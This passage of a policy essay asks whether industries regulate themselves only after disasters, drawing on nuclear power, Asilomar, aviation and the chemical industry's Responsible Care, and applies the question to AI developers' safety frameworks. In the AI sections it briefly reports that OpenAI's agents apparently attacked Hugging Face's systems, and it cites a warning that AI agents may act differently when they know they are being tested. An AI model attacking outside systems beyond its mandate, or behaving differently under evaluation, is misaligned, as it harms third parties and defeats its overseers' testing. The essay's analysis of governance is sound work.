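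Finally, a regulator may be ready to act against firms that ignore their peers. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, describes the classic answer to free riding as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on," meaning that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the rest to. The NRC played that role at Peach Bottom.

These conditions are hard to separate. The UK government's evidence review found that most schemes rely on all or most of the design features it examined, so it is hard to tell which feature made a scheme succeed. A condition that helps self-regulation is a confounder only if it is also connected with disasters. If having few firms makes self-regulation easier but has no such connection, it will not create a false pattern across many industries. With only two or three famous cases, though, it could coincide with disaster by chance and be the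 real explanation for the success of each.

### Self-regulation to forestall a law

The threat of regulation is the cause that economists have worked out in most detail. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that consumers who want a law have to spend time and money organizing, informing themselves and lobbying. Firms can take advantage of this by restraining themselves enough that a law is no longer worth the trouble to consumers.

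An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a law would cut an industry's emissions by 100 tonnes, each tonne cut is worth $1 million to local residents, and a campaign certain to win the law would cost the residents $30 million. If the firms do nothing, the residents will campaign, because they would gain $100 million for $30 million. If the firms voluntarily cut 70 tonnes, the law would add only another 30, which would be worth no more to the residents than the campaign would cost. So the firms cut 70 tonnes and stop. The residents are exactly as well off as if they had paid for the campaign and won the law, while the firms have avoided the last 30 tonnes of cuts.

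If the residents have already built an organization, so that a campaign would cost them only $10 million, the firms must cut 90 tonnes to prevent one. If a campaign would cost more than $100 million, the residents are no threat and the firms need not cut anything. The threat of a campaign therefore determines how far self-regulation goes in this example, even though no accident has occurred.

Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used rising membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of legislation, reasoning that organized citizens can get a law passed more easily. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less, which is evidence that pressure short of a disaster changes what firms do.

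It is less clear that fear of a law was the reason, because firms surrounded by conservationists may also fear boycotts. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives for voluntary pollution cuts, such as avoiding future liability, getting fewer inspections, or encouraging tougher standards that will hurt competitors more. Any of these could produce some of the same pattern. The study also measured pollution, whereas the question here is why rivals create a body to police one another. Forestalling a law benefits even the firms that did nothing to help, so the threat of a law does not by itself stop free riding.

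A voluntary scheme is also poor evidence that firms felt threatened. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), Lyon, one of the model's three authors, considers agreements in which a government gives firms publicity and modest technical help if they reach environmental goals. He argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case, the firms have already avoided the tax. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King warns that self-regulatory institutions may "gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators". In the example above, the residents knew how many tonnes the firms had cut. If they had known only that the firms had a code, that might have been enough to keep them quiet.

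Gunningham and Rees (1997) think that economics gives an incomplete account because it concentrates on individual firms rather than groups. They argue that self-regulation can be effective and efficient in some contexts, and they examine it from five related angles. Three concern the industry itself: the institutions between firms and the state, the "industrial morality" that firms share, and the ways companies build responsibility into their organization. The other two are external pressure and the roles of the state and third parties.

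Rees's history of INPO supplies much of the case that effective self-regulation needs a disaster. His work with Gunningham is compatible with that history but gives the accident a smaller role, as one form of external pressure, which is itself one of several ingredients. If they are right, a disaster could have little effect in an industry with no shared standards and no state backing, while steady pressure might be enough to make self-regulation work in a better-prepared industry.

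### The reply: disasters create the threat

Defenders of the disaster view can accept almost all of this and still argue that disasters help create the threat of regulation. Legislatures seldom threaten an industry without a reason, and a disaster gives them one. In the example above, a disaster can make a campaign easier by attracting members and publicity. It can also create a sense that firms in the industry share a fate. Barnett and King found that chemical accidents did more damage to other firms' share prices after Bhopal, which suggests that investors had learned to treat the industry as a whole.

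On this account the threat of regulation is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. The disaster produces the threat, and the threat produces self-regulation. A confounder, by contrast, comes before the disaster and helps to explain it, or at least to explain why disaster and self-regulation occur together.

Statistics alone cannot always distinguish the two. Suppose that half of all industries under a serious threat of regulation go on to regulate themselves well and that no others do, whether or not they have had a disaster. A researcher who compares only industries under the same level of threat will find that disasters make no difference. That conclusion is right if the threat came first, but wrong if disasters created it, because the comparison then holds constant the means by which disasters have their effect. Sekhon gives a similar warning about studies of whether a voter's race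 affects the chance that their ballot goes uncounted. He writes that if the link vanished once researchers controlled for many other characteristics, it would be unclear what they had found, because race does not vary independently of things like income, education and neighbourhood.

Dates are more useful evidence, because in American nuclear power the federal regulator, the small number of utilities and the muted competition between them were all there before the 1979 accident. The presidential commission, the much stricter inspections and the plan to tie insurance to INPO membership came after it, so they can only be mediators of its effect. This is hard to reconcile with the view that disaster is just a marker, since the favourable conditions were already in place at the time of the earlier Browns Ferry fire and the utilities did not create an INPO then. The accident is the obvious candidate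 for what changed in 1979.

The reply successfully defends the disaster as a cause, but it doesn't show that a disaster is necessary. If an accident works by creating a credible threat, anything else that creates an equally credible threat should work too. Anyone who claims that a disaster is necessary would have to show that nothing else can create such a threat. The toxic chemicals study suggests that something else can create a threat credible enough to produce at least modest cuts in pollution. To find out whether such a threat can also produce anything as demanding as INPO, we have to look at industries that organized without a disaster.

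### Nuclear power as a guide to AI

Much of the case that AI will need its own Three Mile Island is an analogy with nuclear power, and writers on AI already rely heavily on nuclear precedents. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from them, on subjects from arms control to the regulation of power stations. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology while AI has uses across the economy, that software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium, that private companies rather than states lead AI development, and that people disagree far more about AI's dangers. Some of the works in the review also acknowledge that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can test what would have happened otherwise.

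Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it can provide concepts, show what won't work, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. Her review cannot show how often the comparison misleads, because she included only works that used it to make recommendations about AI. But her defence is reasonable for these purposes, since INPO does show that competitors can inspect one another's plants and report unwelcome findings to each other.

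The claim that AI developers will not organize until they have had a disaster uses the analogy differently. It is a causal claim, and it rests on very few cases. Differences between the industries also matter more for this claim. Nuclear utilities in 1979 faced little competition from one another, so an engineer could help a neighbouring company run its reactor better without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for customers, so an accident might lead them to blame one another or advertise their own models as the safe ones, rather than cooperate as the utilities did.

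If disasters merely accompany the conditions that make self-regulation work, rather than produce them, a government deciding what to do about AI should supply those conditions and pay little attention to whether an accident has happened. Frontier AI already has few firms, but it lacks a common insurer with power over all of them, and no American regulator licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. A legislature could change both, although requiring insurance would not by itself give one insurer power over every firm.

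If disasters matter because they make the threat of state action believable, the same measures might still work without a disaster, but they would be harder to bring about. Companies have to believe that the state will act, and politicians who have not seen a catastrophe may be unable to convince them, or may not believe it themselves. Developers would not respond to a bill that everyone expects to fail. In that case an accident would be useful mainly for its effect on legislators, and the practical problem would be to find something else that could persuade them.

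## The view that an expected catastrophe can replace a past one

If a disaster matters mainly because it convinces legislators and rival firms that a danger is real, a convincing enough forecast should have the same effect. Two precedents suggest it sometimes can. In 1974, biologists halted a class of genetic experiments that had not hurt anyone. In 1997, American airlines, pilots and aircraft manufacturers started a joint safety effort, partly because they had calculated how many crashes growing air traffic would cause. AI developers' safety frameworks rest on the same idea, since they commit a company to act on a danger it has only predicted.

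### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, called to talk him out of it, because the bacteria might copy harmful genes and pass them on. Berg held off because, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

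By the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made it much easier to combine DNA from different species. Scientists who heard about the method at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, which might spread cancer. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that a pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research.

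The 11 people who signed the call for a pause included Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to lose from it. Many others protested, but everyone complied.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to lift it. The organizers doubted until the end that the participants would agree on anything. The meeting eventually recommended resuming research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and continuing to put off the most dangerous ones. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, voted against the final statement, as did Cohen.

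A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, adopted the draft as interim rules on the day the conference ended. NIH's full guidelines, issued in July 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and exit showers. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the middle of three levels of biological containment, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

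### Why the scientists complied

NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines, so its role was much like the federal regulator's in nuclear power. But the guidelines came after the pause, so they can't be why scientists stopped work in 1974.

The dates also count against fear of legislation as the reason scientists regulated themselves. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, describes a meeting in March 1977, more than two years after the pause had ended, at which everyone assumed there would be a federal law. Two bills were already before Congress and 14 more would follow, though none passed. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that scientists already worried around the time of the conference that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. That worry may have helped them reach agreement, but the threat was much vaguer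 than a bill.

The pause was also fairly easy to keep. It covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field, some of the field's most eminent people backed it, and everyone expected a conference to review it within months. Cook-Deegan knows of no violations of the pause, but he knows of two violations of the later NIH guidelines, which applied to more people for much longer. In early 1977, San Francisco researchers racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They seem to have misunderstood the rules at first, and one of them later destroyed the bacteria. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

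Asilomar is good evidence against the claim that rivals accept burdensome limits only after a disaster. The researchers were competing hard for discoveries, and companies later followed the guidelines voluntarily. Asilomar is weaker evidence that foresight prevents harm. Grace, who wrote the study for an institute concerned with AI risk, found that the feared dangers were almost non-existent. The guidelines pass the tests of demands and sanctions, but nobody can measure how many accidents they prevented. They did make laboratories more careful in general, at a time when many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes.

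The forecast also covered only the near term. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that the conference spent little time on dangers more than five years away because existing techniques already raised enough problems. The organizers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. An essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this kind of self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but ultimately made the public distrust them. The public had little say in which risks counted, and companies that set their own limits before any accident can be criticized for the same reason.

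### A forecast of a crash every week

Commercial flying became much safer after the 1950s, but by the 1990s progress had stalled. Bozin, a safety director at the US airlines' trade association, writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that airlines worldwide had been losing about 1.4 aircraft per million flights for ten years. Boeing expected the number of large jets in service to almost double by 2016.

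If the accident rate stays the same, doubling the number of flights doubles the expected number of crashes. Airlines lost 226 aircraft in accidents between 1988 and 1997, or about 23 a year. Doubling that gives about 45, nearly one a week. The Los Angeles Times' *World Airlines Meet to Discuss Safety* reported in November 1997 that the world's airlines, some of which expected traffic to double by 2010, feared weekly crashes. In the United States, *Aviation Safety* (2000), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that fatal accidents on commercial flights could rise from six a year to nine by 2007. Passengers would see more crashes in the news even though each flight was as safe as before.

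Actual crashes also put pressure on the industry. From July 1994 to January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to an article in AeroSafety World (2007) by Robert Matthews, a government accident analyst who took part in the programme. After a Boeing 747 crashed off Long Island in 1996, the White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. In January 1997 the airlines' association, Boeing and a pilots' union formed an industry safety team, and a month later the commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. As with INPO, the industry organized when it knew a government commission was at work but before the commission had reported.

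Government agencies joined the industry's team in 1998 to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), although some accounts date CAST to 1997. Its first group of experts worked backwards from ten well-documented accidents in which pilots had flown a working aircraft into the ground. The group set out the events that led to each one and proposed 106 measures, each of which might have prevented at least one of the accidents. A second group then worked out which measures were practical and affordable. Membership remained voluntary, but each organization sent someone senior enough to commit it to act. By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

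CAST's analysts estimated that its work had reduced risk by 73 percent by 2007, a little short of the goal. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that overall fatality risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, but NHTSA (2016), the federal road safety agency, attributes that fall to new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as to CAST. Early on it was hard to tell what was working. GAO found in 2000 that only one of the five teams that had begun to put measures into effect under the wider federal initiative had devised a way to judge whether its measures helped.

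This makes aviation a weaker precedent for foresight than Asilomar. The forecast mattered because it meant that a good, steady safety record was no longer enough. But the industry made it by projecting past crashes forward, when 841 deaths were still recent. CAST was also a partnership with government, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may increase its inspections of an airline that has not assessed the risks CAST identifies. AI developers can't make the same calculation, because nobody knows how often AI systems cause catastrophes.

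### How a safety framework turns a prediction into a duty

AI developers start instead from what a model can do. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. It requires tests for that capability and sets out the safeguards needed if a model has it. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree in advance on what to do if tests show that a model has the capability.

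Anthropic published the first such policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, which resemble NIH's four levels of containment. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded dangerous capabilities up to a top level called "Critical".

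At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries adopted the idea in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in early 2025, defining the threshold at which a risk became intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company for breaking its commitments.

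Another weakness is that the framework requires nothing if a test misses the capability. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn* that the evidence from current testing is thin, and that AI agents may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

### Whether the promises bind

For a while, the frameworks did change what companies did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of its framework's third level. It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. In February 2026, OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical. Neither company was responding to an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. These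 steps cost the companies fairly little, though, because they could still sell the models.

A pause is a far greater sacrifice. Anthropic rewrote its policy in the same month, February 2026, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

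Anthropic still expected catastrophe, and its chief executive was calling for an industry-wide slowdown seven months later. So the rewrite is better evidence of free riding than of a loss of foresight. A company that pauses alone takes all the losses from the pause, while its rivals keep building the systems it fears. The biologists of 1974 avoided this problem because they all stopped together. Their pause was also short, whereas Anthropic's original pledge had no time limit.

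The rewrite also shows that a company's promise to itself does little to bind it once keeping the promise becomes expensive. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and a breach can lead to a fine. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

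### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a predicted danger can still restrain a developer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical cyber capability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

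Some of this clearly came from foresight. A company with no framework could have described Astra however it liked, but OpenAI had written the Critical level into its framework in 2023, when no model was close to reaching it. The 2025 version required safeguards during a Critical model's development as well as before its release. OpenAI had also applied the High level in February, five months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

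But OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out that attack, and it issued the warning about Astra 18 days later. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules because of the incident. The attack also gave OpenAI direct evidence of what its agents could do to a real company's computers, which it would otherwise have had to infer from tests. The timing suggests that the category came from foresight and that the incident affected how strictly OpenAI applied it. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have restricted Astra as much if the attack hadn't happened.

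OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after it declared the model Critical. The restrictions removed some valuable uses and delayed some work, but they did not keep the company's most capable model off the market. OpenAI's conduct therefore shows that a forecast backed by an incident can lead a developer to restrict a product, but not that a forecast alone would lead one to give up a product.

### Nothing to lose yet, and nobody to enforce

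Nuclear utilities organized after they had all suffered for one company's accident. AI developers have not yet shared a loss on that scale, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that they will make sacrifices to avoid one they have only imagined. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organizational disasters at the University of Bath, thinks they already have enough reason to act. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he argues that AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. Out of self-preservation, he says, they should evaluate one another's models before release, agree on limits for certain capabilities, and let independent auditors check compliance.

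Bhardwaj gives self-interest a large role but does not think it is enough. He writes that private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority, with the state as a "background enforcer". His main example fits the opposing view better than his own. He notes that American support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, and the utilities created INPO after that decline had begun to hurt them.

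Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described even higher stakes for AI companies. He told the conference covered by Computer Weekly that after a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster, people would demand that AI be shut down, and trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted. If developers believe this, they have a strong collective reason to act now, but each would still be tempted to free ride.

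People also disagree about a danger far more before an accident than after one. Meta's refusal to coordinate is partly such a disagreement. The biologists disagreed too. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier meeting in 1973 that scientists should accept some risk, because safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and slow the fight against cancer. Others dismissed the fears as speculative. The biologists could still agree on a pause because the doubters only had to wait a few months for a conference. It is much harder for a company to agree to hold back a profitable model for an unknown period because of fears it doesn't share.

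The lack of an outside enforcer is the most serious difference from both precedents. NIH paid for most of the research that its guidelines covered, and the FAA already regulated the airlines. No comparable funder or regulator backs the AI frameworks, and California's law mainly holds companies to rules they write themselves. A defender of foresight can point out that the 1974 pause worked before NIH had any guidelines to enforce, but it lasted only seven months. The rules that lasted for years were backed by a funder. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, and address recommendations to national regulators as well as industry groups.

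### Making an expected loss costly today

Insurance could supply both the missing loss and the missing enforcer. A company that must insure against a catastrophe pays for the risk every year, whether or not it happens.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this could make. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that halves the risk and costs $200 million a year would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year, but it would save the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the law required $50 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be at least $500 million a year, and the safeguard would cut it by $250 million.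 The company would then buy the safeguard to save money, even if its managers thought the danger was exaggerated.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could correct several problems, including competition for market share, the overconfidence of founders in a young industry, and companies being "judgment-proof", the legal term for being unable to pay for the harm they might do. He thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the few major developers it insures. It would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies tend to exclude. The developers would then have the same reason to want one another inspected as the nuclear utilities, whose mutual insurer demanded INPO's evaluations of Peach Bottom.

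Insurance can also make companies more careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout accepts this, and argues that insurance does more good than harm only if the insurer monitors its customers and charges riskier ones more. He would therefore bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would in effect be insuring itself. Some insurers in other industries have charged too little to win business, but a single mutual would have less reason to do so.

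The example also assumed that the insurer knew the risk was 1 in 100 and could tell when a safeguard had halved it. An AI insurer would have no record of past catastrophes and would have to rely on the same limited tests as the safety frameworks. If it underestimated the risk, its premium would falsely reassure developers. Even a rough premium would be better than none if it rose when a developer took more risk. But Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form unless a law requires the coverage, and legislators would have to pass that law based on a forecast.

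## Whether a disaster is enough: the chemical industry after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from Union Carbide's Bhopal plant. Barnett and King put the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, with many thousands more injured, and call it the deadliest industrial accident on record. If a disaster is enough to make an industry regulate itself seriously, Bhopal should have been enough. American chemical companies responded with the Responsible Care programme and spent millions of dollars advertising their new openness, but for about 15 years no outsider had to check whether a company was following the programme.

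### What Canada had before Bhopal

Responsible Care started in Canada, and its principles are older than the Bhopal disaster, which is usually credited with inspiring them. The Chemical Institute of Canada's *Responsible Care* traces the principles to the "Mississauga Miracle" of 1979, when a train carrying chemicals derailed near Toronto and nobody died. Industry leaders and officials realized afterwards how unclear it had been who was in charge of safety.

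In 1983 the Canadian government commissioned 12 industry leaders to study what part government should play in regulating chemicals. Their report came out in February 1984, ten months before Bhopal, and contained a statement of guiding principles that all of them had signed, according to CIAC's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. (CIAC is the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada, the trade association that runs the programme there.)

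The association launched Responsible Care under that name in 1985, after Bhopal. CIAC's *Responsible Care timeline* dates the first meeting of an advisory panel of academics, environmental leaders and community members to 1986. The panel's work later contributed to six codes of practice.

The Canadian industry got the idea from a near miss and from a government that was asking how far to regulate it, not from Bhopal. This account comes largely from the industry, which has reason to prefer a story in which it acted before a scandal forced it to, but a report published in February 1984 can't have been a response to a leak that December. Still, principles are easy to sign, and nobody can say whether these would have grown into a programme without Bhopal.

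Bhopal did much more to spread the programme. Robert Kennedy, a later chief executive of Union Carbide, said that Bhopal more than anything else had put American companies on the path to Responsible Care. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The figure is now 73, according to CIAC (2025), and 96 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers take part.

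### The American version

Americans' opinion of the chemical industry, already poor in 1980, had worsened by 1990. The share with a favourable view fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40 to 58 percent, according to polls that King and Lenox cite. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Insurers made little distinction either, and became wary even of chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. One broker said that Bhopal had given them an excuse to refuse cover.

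The industry worked through its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council). A handful of sulphuric acid producers had founded it in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation. In 1985 the association launched a programme to inform people living near plants and prepare for emergencies. It then took up Responsible Care, in 1988 by some accounts, and the members ratified it in October 1989.

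Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the safe use of products, and relations with neighbours, and listed more than 100 management practices. They specified what procedures and specialist staff a company should have, but each company set its own targets.

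Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. Companies could "move at the pace that's right for them", in the association's words, as long as they reported some progress. The association said it would expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. It had begun to contact members that seemed slow and offer them help. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

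Outsiders who tried to check got little help. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organization, phoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about their environmental and safety policies, which the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question.

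### Members polluted more than similar firms

King and Lenox's work started the argument over whether Responsible Care made any difference. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register, and weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, then scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction, so that a firm wouldn't score badly just for making dirty products.

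The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. Their plants were also dirtier, even compared with others in the same line of business. This fits the idea that firms with the most to lose if the industry's reputation suffers will do the most to protect it, but it also fits the idea that poor performers join to deflect criticism.

After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. Once the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning the attention of campaigners and others towards the firms outside it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, which Lenox later attributed mainly to public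 pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The finding that members did worse is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies entirely on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. King and Lenox were fairly confident that membership had not helped, but much less confident that it had done harm.

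Their method also had trouble with the fact that firms choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join in order to learn from others, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the programme's standards now costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so any change in pollution there is probably the programme's doing. (The argument fails if Dow's engineers carry what they learned in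 New Jersey to Louisiana, which is hard to rule out.)

They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of average progress. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee in some versions of the model and no clear difference in others. But neither this work nor King and Lenox's found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

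### Members had fewer accidents

Pollution was only part of what Responsible Care was for, and it wasn't what had happened at Bhopal. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, turned to accidents over the same years, at 2,963 plants. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, the definition in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

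Membership in the programme reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3 percent. That implies a drop from roughly 4.3 to 1.3.

This estimate depends on an assumption much like the one in the Dow example. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assume that pressure from pollution regulators affects whether a firm joins but has no separate effect on its accidents. A company that rebuilds a plant to satisfy pollution inspectors might well also make it safer, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute that improvement to the programme. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though matching can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

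The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that either the programme helped mainly early on or the rest of the industry caught up.

### How both results can hold

The same programme made plants safer and dirtier in the same years, which makes sense because an explosion cost a company far more than a routine release of solvent. Barnett and King found that an average accident, with three or four employees injured, cut the responsible company's share price by about 1.4 percent, and by another 2.6 percent if an employee died. A firm that learned from other members how to prevent explosions therefore had a strong financial reason to use that knowledge. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that following safety rules is in a plant's own interest whether or not anyone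 audits it.

Cutting routine emissions often costs a company money it doesn't get back. Companies do it partly because neighbours, campaigners and officials press them to, and joining a respected programme can relieve that pressure. Before looking at the data, King and Lenox had predicted that firms might join to escape scrutiny and then make less effort. Firms can do this with emissions, because outsiders have to find the figures in a register and adjust them for toxicity and plant size, but not with accidents, since a company can't hide a death by belonging to Responsible Care.

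If this explanation is right, Responsible Care helped companies share knowledge they already wanted but failed when it asked them to give something up. On the four tests of substantive self-regulation, the early programme had no outside inspection, never used its only sanction, and made loose demands, while its measured results were good for accidents and bad for pollution. The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people, but it was not enough to produce anything better.

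### What the shareholders got

The benefit to shareholders helps explain why companies kept Responsible Care going. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical company reduced the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent in the five years after Bhopal, then became negligible once the programme had begun.

To test whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal by then, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their model. It had no significant effect. The improvement came from accidents at members of the association. Before the programme, these had lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents elsewhere, and Responsible Care more than cancelled the difference. The model explains only 1 or 2 percent of the movement in share prices, which is normal for a study of how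 one kind of news affects them.

Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving people information before and after an accident. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and a city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier fears, mostly because the company had been open with him. Large firms also helped small ones respond to emergencies.

The programme did nothing to solve free riding, because non-members gained as much from it as members did. When a member had an accident, the programme protected the share prices of both groups equally well.

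### Bringing in the auditors

The association knew that the programme lacked credibility. In 1996 it added a voluntary review by people from other companies. The reviewers checked whether a firm had suitable management systems, but did not look for breaches of regulations or measure emissions. When the Public Interest Research Group repeated its telephone survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information that the programme required.

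By 2002, the law also required most of what Responsible Care asked of its members. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Some members had started to distance themselves from the programme by then.

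In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. From 2005, accredited firms audited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Every member had to finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. King says in a Tuck School of Business article that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

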